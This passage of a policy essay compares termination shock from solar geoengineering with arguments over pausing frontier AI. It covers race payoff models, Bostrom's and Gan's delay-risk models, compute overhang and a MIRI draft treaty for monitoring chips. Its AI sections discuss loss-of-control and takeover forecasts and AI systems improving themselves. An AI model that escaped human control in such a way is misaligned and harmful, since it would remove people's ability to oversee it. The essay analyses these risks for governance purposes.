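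After a sudden stop, the temperature would end up about the same as if nobody had ever used the particles. The danger is the speed of the warming, which would leave ecosystems "very little time to adapt", as Kelly McCusker said in the University of Washington's *Embarking on geoengineering then stopping would speed up global warming* (2014). Rainfall would change quickly too. *Rapid and Extensive Warming Following Cessation of Solar Radiation Management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) found that almost half of land areas would tend to get drier, even though total rainfall would rise.

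### How fast species would have to move

After an abrupt stop, species would have to move almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate, according to a 2018 study by Christopher Trisos and colleagues (described in SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*). The team used four climate models to simulate a programme that began in 2020, added a quarter of the sulphur dioxide released by the Pinatubo eruption every year, and ended abruptly in 2070.

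They measured how fast a given temperature moves across the map by dividing the yearly warming by the change in temperature per kilometre. If a plain warms by 0.05 °C a year and is 0.01 °C cooler for each kilometre north, an animal has to move five kilometres north a year to stay equally cool. In the decade after the stop, the median speed was 10.4 kilometres a year on land and 12.8 in the ocean. Species have recently shifted their ranges by about 1.7 kilometres a year on average. In the areas richest in mammals, the required speed was faster than 93% of the mammal species studied can typically spread. On 29% of land, the suitable temperature and the suitable rainfall also moved in sharply different directions at more than double their usual speeds, so a species following one would lose the other.

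These speeds measure exposure to danger, and the team did not use them to estimate the number of extinctions. Some species can tolerate a few warmer decades without moving. The team also chose a sudden start and a sudden, permanent stop to find the upper limit of the harm.

### The case that a shock is avoidable

Parker and Irvine (2018) object in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that researchers had studied how bad a shock would be but hardly how likely it was. They argue that a shock would happen only if the particles were offsetting a lot of warming, the flights stopped suddenly, and nobody restarted them for many months.

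The delay occurs because the particles fall out gradually and the oceans respond slowly. A month after the last flight, 92% of the particles would still be in the air, and half would remain after more than eight months. SRM360 reports a later estimate that a one-year interruption would reduce the cooling by about 20%, and that the lost cooling would return once flights resumed. The operators would therefore have months to repair the system.

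Spare aircraft would also be cheap for a large country. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for the initial hardware and $12.5 billion a year to run the programme, at the high end of the estimates they had. They calculate that the United States or China could lose 70% of its economy and still pay for it with less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War shrank Europe's economy by 21%. If several countries kept aircraft ready, an attack or disaster in one of them wouldn't end the cooling.

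A government that wanted to stop could do so slowly. Parker and Irvine suggest 50 years for each degree of masked warming, which adds 0.2 °C a decade. For 1 °C, the two ways of stopping compare as follows, leaving out new greenhouse warming:

| Years after the exit begins | Warming returned after a sudden stop | Warming returned in a 50-year phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 °C | 0.02 °C |
| 5 | 0.55 °C | 0.10 °C |
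| 10 | 0.80 °C | 0.20 °C |
| 20 | 0.96 °C | 0.40 °C |
| 50 | 1.00 °C | 1.00 °C |

A small programme could stop at once. Parker and Irvine put the limit at about 0.4 °C of long-run cooling, because roughly half of the eventual warming after a sudden stop, or 0.2 °C, would arrive within ten years. Applying Jones and colleagues' rebound rate to the cooling already achieved gives a stricter limit of about 0.25 °C.

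### Which of these assumptions are political

The months of delay follow from physics, and most climate scientists would accept them. The price of the aircraft is an engineering estimate that could be too low. The rest of the argument depends on what governments would do.

Protection against a sudden stop may go unbought even though it is cheap. Parker and Irvine say it would be "absurdly reckless" for capable countries not to prepare, but they also mention the failed levees in New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where rich countries had prepared too little. A spare fleet that sits idle for 40 years would be easy to cut from a budget.

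Other states would also have to be willing and able to take over. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is developing proprietary particles. If the world came to rely on particles whose formula was secret, a successor might have to switch to sulphur and quickly learn its side effects. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature. That is reassuring about reckless starts, but if the reason is that few can afford it, fewer states could step in after a failure.

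Parker and Irvine conclude that nobody could end the cooling alone if many states could provide it, because the others would carry on. Later that year, *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) examined a way round this, in which a state might counter the cooling by releasing something that warms the planet or neutralises the particles. The threat of such a release might deter a country from starting without consent, or it might lead to a contest over the temperature.

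Parker and Irvine acknowledge that if nobody can stop the cooling alone, poor countries that suffer from it, perhaps through failed rains, might have no way to end it. They expect any side effects worse than the rapid warming after a sudden stop to show up while the programme is still small. That is plausible for large physical effects, but a government might blame a drought on the particles whether or not they caused it, and act on that belief.

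Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that the players failed in all three to agree on how to govern aerosol injection. National sovereignty and strategic rivalry drove the talks more than the climate did, and the players often ignored the scientists. These results are a reason not to assume that an orderly, jointly run system will be in place before the cooling begins. But the role-plays were about setting up rules, so they don't show that real governments would let an existing programme collapse with a shock months away.

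### Why the exit has to come first

The stopping rule compares continuing the programme with ending it, but dependence on the particles means that sudden and gradual endings have to be assessed separately. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and its chance is 5% if the programme continues, 30% if it stops overnight and 2% if it winds down over decades. Stopping overnight would add 250 units to the expected loss, so someone who considered only that option would conclude that the programme has to run for ever. Winding down would reduce the expected loss by 30 units, so it is worthwhile if everything given up along the way comes to less than that.

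The danger of continuing also builds up over time. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) presents an economic model that treats the masked warming as a debt. The chance of a stop is the same every year, but the damage from a stop rises faster than the amount of masked warming. At a 0.5% chance per year, the chance of a stop within a century is about 39%. The model assumes that flights never resume after a stop, which Parker and Irvine dispute, so it probably overstates the danger where backups exist. It still helps the case for a gradual exit. If the damage grew with the square of the masked warming, phasing out the mask steadily over 50 years would carry about a third of the expected damage of keeping it in full for those 50 years, because a stop later in the phase-out would unmask less warming.

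But a gradual phase-out keeps warming slow only if greenhouse warming has nearly stopped. If the planet is still warming by 0.2 °C a decade, a phase-out that adds another 0.2 °C a decade doubles the rate. McCusker and colleagues found that the speed of the rebound depends mainly on the level of greenhouse gases, so only large emission cuts made at the same time can reduce the danger. Some researchers therefore want plans and money for removing carbon dioxide in place before aerosol use begins. If removal lowered the underlying warming by 0.1 °C a decade, a programme offsetting 0.4 °C of warming could be phased out over 40 years without any rise in temperature.

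*Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) considers limited use of this kind, citing modelling in which cancelling half the warming, rather than all of it, would reduce harmful changes in most regions. In *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, Malm (2022) questions what he calls the "rationalist-optimist" case, in which aerosols hold off the worst heat while society deals with the cause. He considers capitalist society incapable of addressing climate breakdown, and relief from the heat could give it another reason to delay.

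A low limit on the cooling is the most useful safeguard, since below a few tenths of a degree the operators can still safely switch it off. But the limit runs into Collingridge's problem, because so little cooling may be hard to distinguish from natural variation, and some side effects might become clear only at levels where stopping quickly is no longer safe. Governments would also be tempted to raise the limit after each hot summer. An agreed schedule for winding down, with backup aircraft in several countries, would be much easier to negotiate before anyone depends on the country that runs the flights.

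### Experiments, companies and a proposed ban

Researchers have found it hard to run even tiny outdoor tests. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose. SRM360 lists it as one of three cancelled outdoor experiments. Harvard's SCoPEx experiment would have released very small quantities of particles to study how they behave in the stratosphere, but the university gave it up in 2024 after years of dispute over governance and consent.

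Private investment has continued. According to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026), Stardust wants governments as customers and has hired lobbyists in Washington, though it says it is doing research, not deployment. Make Sunsets, a small American company, already launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits". It has 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). It launches far too few balloons for stopping to matter, but a large programme would need a more secure funder.

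Public research is growing too. In 2025 ARIA announced 22 projects on cooling the climate, with £56.8 million in funding. Five involve outdoor experiments, and the only one in the stratosphere will expose samples to the air and retrieve them without releasing anything, according to SRM360. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) lists 45 research activities meant to settle whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly or should rule it out. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

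Opponents of solar geoengineering would rather not start it. Hundreds of researchers want governments to stop paying for research in the field and have put their names to a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, according to Heatmap News. The danger of a sudden stop is a good argument for their position, because the world can't become dependent on a technology it doesn't use. They can also point to Stardust's lobbyists as a sign that research creates companies with an interest in deployment.

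Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, replies for ARIA that current policies lead to at least 2.8 °C of warming, and that without independent evidence somebody might deploy the technology without proper public scrutiny. Korzekwa adds that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that the evidence is missing partly because they have blocked the experiments. Ending public funding would not stop private investors, and might leave companies as the main source of information about their own products.

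These objections are strong against a ban on research but weak against a ban on large-scale use. Termination shock becomes possible only after years of substantial cooling, so it is a poor reason to forbid computer models or a balloon that returns with its samples. Drawing the line between research and deployment would still be difficult. In ARIA's simulations, governments exploited the lack of agreement about where that line falls to protect their own experiments. An annual cap on the tonnes of material each country may release would be harder to exploit in this way than a ban on "deployment", provided other countries could measure the releases.

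## Four arguments that AI development cannot be stopped

Many people already depend on AI, whereas nobody yet depends on aerosols to cool the planet. Developers also keep making AI more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all develop frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the head of Alibaba, in China, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American lead over China is short. Gan cites an August 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stood still.

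The main fear is that people lose control of AI for good. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives this a 75% chance if development runs at full speed. Gan also cites a 25% forecast for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, and none is a measurement, but even the lowest is several times the 1% risk that the taxi passengers would refuse. People who accept such figures may still argue that AI development has to go on because nobody can stop a useful technology, a rival would win, people would die because of the delay, or extra time wouldn't make AI any safer.

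### Has anyone stopped a useful technology?

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

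Such cases are easy to miss because histories give more attention to weapons that were built than to proposals that were abandoned. When people do come across an abandoned proposal, they tend to assume it would never have worked. Maas thinks this makes us too pessimistic about restraint, and he is probably right. But he also finds that many of the projects ended because they looked too expensive or unnecessary, or because their backers lost a bureaucratic fight. Hardly anyone had a use for Teller's bomb, for example, so it isn't very surprising that nobody built it. Worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seem to have been the main reason in only a few cases.

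The research group AI Impacts looked for harder cases, where a lot of money or many lives were at stake. Korzekwa summarises three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made a nuclear plant about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks regulators resist such pressure partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

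He has a doubt about his own examples because their benefits were hard for anyone to profit from. Nuclear power's cleaner air helps millions of people a little, and a vaccine maker wouldn't have sold many more doses by starting a month earlier. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, when the technology was far weaker than it is now.

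AI also lacks most of the features that Maas associates with unilateral restraint. Countries have found it easier to drop a technology that takes a long time to develop and earns nothing during that time, or one that a single institution controls. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies build it. It may also have a feature on his list, public dislike, since 64% of Americans in a 2025 poll said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

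Nuclear power is a closer match for AI than sawmills are, as long as frontier models need huge data centres that outsiders can find. But Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds fewer reduces the danger even if its neighbours carry on. A single powerful AI system might endanger everybody, so it wouldn't be enough for some countries to stop, as Italy did when it banned nuclear power while France embraced it.

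The claim that nobody can stop a useful technology is therefore false as a general rule. It may still be true when competitors each have a great deal to gain, but there is little historical evidence about such cases.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that if America stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A few months earlier, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had set out similar reasoning as a game in order to argue against it. In the game, two states each decide whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans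 at every kind of thinking. The table gives one state's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

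Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table overstates the payoff when both states race. Racing leads both to neglect safety, and it makes several kinds of disaster more likely, such as losing control of the AI or one state starting a war to keep the other from winning. The paper therefore lowers that payoff from 2 to 1.

It also lowers the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. A small lead might not give a military advantage, and a large one would be hard to keep. A rival state could steal the model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of security. It could also sabotage the data centres. If AI began to improve itself so fast that the lead became enormous, the developer would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would win.

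Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, the race makes loss of control and war between great powers more likely, so it threatens the security that states hope to gain from it. Each state would then prefer to hold back if the other did too, but neither trusts the other to do so.

All these payoffs are judgements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, but a different judgement could easily change that order. If racing alone is still worth 4, racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as a shared race is better than holding back alone. Even with both changes, a state whose rival is racing gets 1 by joining in and 0 by holding back.

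The paper argues that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. It takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. In July 2025 it also said that no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. That claim can go out of date quickly.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

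Roussel and colleagues replace the fixed payoffs with formulas, so that a reader can see which beliefs lead to which choice. Two states decide once whether to pause or race. Four quantities affect the result:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, which falls on both states and is measured against a safe win worth 1
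- technological uncertainty, σ, which the paper describes as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible

One state always wins in the formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

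If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Suppose the two are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, but a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%.

If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, C is 3. A state that races while its rival pauses then gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5, so a state whose rival has paused does better by pausing too. The next table gives the payoffs for this value of C and two others.

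| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, both states want a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the third, a state should pause even if its rival carries on. The appendix gives the points where the best choice changes. It is worth pausing alongside a rival that has paused when

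C ≥ W/0.15 × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (chance of losing an even contest of choices) − 1

When two states are evenly matched, the chance of losing is 0.5, and C must be at least 1.6. For pausing alone to be worthwhile, C must be about 8.9.

The fourth outcome appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is still 3. The leader should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard gets 0.12 if it pauses too, but 0.15 if it races, since cutting corners triples its chance of winning to 38%. So the leader pauses and the laggard races. A large lead makes it safer for the leader to pause alone, but it can make a joint pause harder to achieve.

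The model's results are also consistent with the stopping rule on what happens when one state leaves the race alone. When two evenly matched states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them stops, the other wins 82% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%. If both stop, it falls to zero.

That last figure is too generous because the model assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that somebody still gets superintelligence safely in the end. A real pause might achieve neither. The model also lets the states choose only once, so nobody can cheat later or respond to cheating. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, or if σ doubles, a joint pause becomes worthwhile when C is about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

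In practice, governments' decisions depend on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't establish that any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Two members of the team also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban.

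The argument about rivals is a good argument against one side stopping alone when both are equally advanced, unless a catastrophe would be many times worse than losing the race. It is a much weaker argument against both sides stopping together, though each would need some assurance that the other had stopped, which a treaty might or might not provide.

### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

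Bostrom's case for risky surgery starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and, in its simplest form, offers only a choice between launching superintelligence now and never. He then lets the patient wait for a better surgeon. Every year of waiting, some people die whom superintelligence could have saved, but safety research also cuts the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed proportion. His formula for the best date comes down to launching when the risk has fallen to

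(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The speed of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 if research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
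| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, a short delay is therefore best when the risk is substantial and research reduces it quickly. If research is very slow, launching at once is best even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would hardly reduce the risk and people would keep dying in the meantime.

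Bostrom expects a pause to achieve the most once developers have a finished system, so he advises moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before release, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

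The model's death rate is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of eight billion. Bostrom uses 2.5% because he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and that the same share die every year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year. That rate may be about right over several decades, as the people alive today grow old, but it is about three times too high for the next few years. If the formula uses 0.8% and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes several years.

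If superintelligence ended all deaths on the day of its launch, delaying the launch by a year would lead to 62 million deaths. But if that year lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, the delay would still save more of the people alive today than would die because of it.

A larger objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. An older model shows how much this omission matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers what is best for humanity as a whole, so the danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, and safety research cut the launch risk by 10% a year, it would be best to launch once the launch risk fell to about 1%. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

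In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects even what living people want. He thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Many people care about their grandchildren and about people not yet born. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

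One reader who commented on Bostrom's paper argued that earlier generations were dying too, so by the same reasoning they should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Replying to a different reader, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it might be part of a more complicated one.

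That is a fair defence of the paper, but it greatly weakens the claim that delay does too much harm. Bostrom has a strong case against a permanent ban, particularly for people who are old or ill now and have the most to lose by waiting. A pause of a year or two would also cause some loss, but a small one compared with the risks that most people in this debate take seriously, provided the time makes a launch safer.

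### Would extra time make AI any safer?

Safety researchers may need stronger models before they can learn much about controlling them, in which case a pause would delay their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is one of the better arguments for speed. They reply that racing gives researchers less time with each model. If development goes twice as fast, a new model replaces the old one in half the time.

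Gan provides a way to work out how much a pause is worth. His model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats the top human experts at practically every kind of thinking. The AI Futures Project expects this to take 18 months at full speed, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

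λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The first term, h(F), is the state risk from having a model of that capability in use, and the second is the step risk from moving to a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both kinds of risk. If the state and step risks would each be 0.02 a month with no safety knowledge, an S of 0.69 lowers their total from 0.04 to 0.02.

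During a pause Ḟ is zero, so only the state risk remains, while researchers add to S and make every later month less dangerous. Gan calculates the value of a month's pause as

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use while waiting. At the start of the period, m is 0.086. A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Since w is only 0.002, the month is worth 0.119 − 0.002, or 0.117. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

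A full year's pause lowers the risk to 40%, but only because Gan chose m to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about that level. Someone who thinks safety research is useless should set m at zero, and then a pause only adds risk, though a one-month pause at the start adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. So even someone with serious doubts about safety research has much more to gain than to lose from an early pause.

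An early pause can still make sense if stronger models make better research subjects. Gan tests a version in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. In that version, the best time for a year's pause is just after month nine, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. A pause at the very start still cuts it by 45 points.

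But a badly designed slowdown can do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of compute used for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because dangerous models stay in use longer before development finishes. Making companies do their research with older models raises it by 17 points.

### Is it ever too late to stop?

In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises from below 0.005 a month to 1.2, and three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months. Gan assumed this pattern on the grounds that stronger models are harder to control. If he is right, the argument that development has gone too far to stop is wrong for most of the period. At month 15, only about a quarter of the total hazard has passed, and continuing would mean a 65% chance of catastrophe.

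To avoid that risk, it would have to withdraw the latest model or restrict it heavily, as well as stop training new ones. By month 15, the state risk of the latest model is about 0.05 a month, so keeping it in ordinary use for another year would be more dangerous than everything the society had already survived. For the same reason, a pause that starts in about month 16 or later, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, increases the total risk. The model in use is already so dangerous, and there is little development left for new knowledge to make safer.

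### The worry about stored-up computing power

If chip factories keep working during a pause, companies will have far more compute when it ends. They might then make a sudden leap instead of a series of smaller steps. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang, and the AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement to stop could create one. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the worst case, he writes, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and then nobody could control them.

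Something similar happened with the land speed record. Progress stalled when the Second World War began, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. When drivers began putting jet engines in cars in the 1960s, the record shot up within two years. But it is hard to think of many other examples. A long ban on new AI models would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the stock of chips might grow more slowly than it does today.

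In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points if compute doubles every six months, even when safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the extra compute afterwards moves developers through the dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk.

The result depends on the assumption that a step carries the same total danger however fast developers take it. Few people who worry about an overhang would accept that. A leap that left no time for testing, or for governments to react, could easily be worse than the same progress spread over a year. Gan says so too, and nobody has data that would settle the question.

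But developers wouldn't have to use all their new chips at once. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples during a year's pause. A company that used half its compute for capability research before the pause could return to its original pace with an eighth of its new total, and use much of the rest for safety. Companies in a race wouldn't do this voluntarily, so governments would have to agree on a limit before the pause began, when nobody yet had idle chips to protect.

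## Proposed treaties to halt the most advanced AI

Two rivals who would both gain from stopping still need an agreement that neither can secretly break. Researchers have drafted several such agreements for AI, and two of the most detailed differ on when to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, would halt development before AI can do the research that produces stronger AI. The AI Futures Project would let development continue under joint American and Chinese supervision, then pause it once AI matches the best human experts.

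### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute consists of machines that somebody has to buy, house and power. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most of these chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

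Big data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think intelligence services could probably find any site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They are unsure about sites equal to 1,000, and expect those equal to fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Compute is also easy to count. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though negotiators might prefer to limit those. But the number of operations in a training run is the number of chips times their speed times the running time. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A treaty that limits the size of unmonitored groups of chips would therefore slow secret training.

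A limit on compute wouldn't stop AI from improving, though. Better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer at the legal limit could train a model that would take 27 times as much compute today. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft has 15 articles. Under Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a developer intended. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent rule, although its main ban depends on purpose.

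Article III puts the United States and China in charge through a council on which each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work and can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. |
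| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Above 10^23, as further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, since many are already publicly available, but nobody could legally train them much further.

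Articles V to VII cover chips. Members would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared data centre. They would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would monitor chip factories and follow each new chip to a declared site. The council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile enough chips to leave the treaty and race to build more advanced AI.

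Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to see what the chips are doing, and could rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Slow network cables are a cheap safeguard. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions, so chips on slow cables can still answer questions but can't train a large model. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch off the chips.

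Under Articles VIII and IX, members would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous of this work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could therefore interview these people, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. That is far more intrusive than what biologists agreed to in 1974, and it might still fail, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could be working on a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

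### Catching and punishing cheats

Under Article X, members would pool their intelligence, offer asylum to whistleblowers and open suspicious sites to inspectors within 24 hours. But each of these surprise inspections needs the consent of the whole council, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and relying on their spies to find out what it misses. Other members could also take a refusal as a warning.

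Article XI would give a member accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If other measures failed, Article XII would let any member with credible evidence sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. The attacker would have to announce its purpose and stop when the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these terms because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The threat is believable against a small country, but against China or the United States it is open to Acheson's objection to Baruch's penalties, that punishing a great power means war whatever the treaty permits.

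States outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips, or the machines for making them, from members. This would give them a reason to join, as the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol did. Articles XIII and XIV provide for tests of newly trained models and a review conference every three years. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date, and a member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. A country that left could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence, so leaving wouldn't free it from the treaty's main restriction.

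The MIRI team considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. The team chose to keep the chips and monitor them, which would let a cheat develop dangerous AI much sooner. It also judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable of speeding up AI research much. Once models can do that, inspectors have to check what existing models are being used for as well as whether anyone is training new ones, which is much harder. The draft treaty would therefore be less effective the longer governments waited to adopt such an agreement. The team acknowledged that there was no political will for it in 2025.

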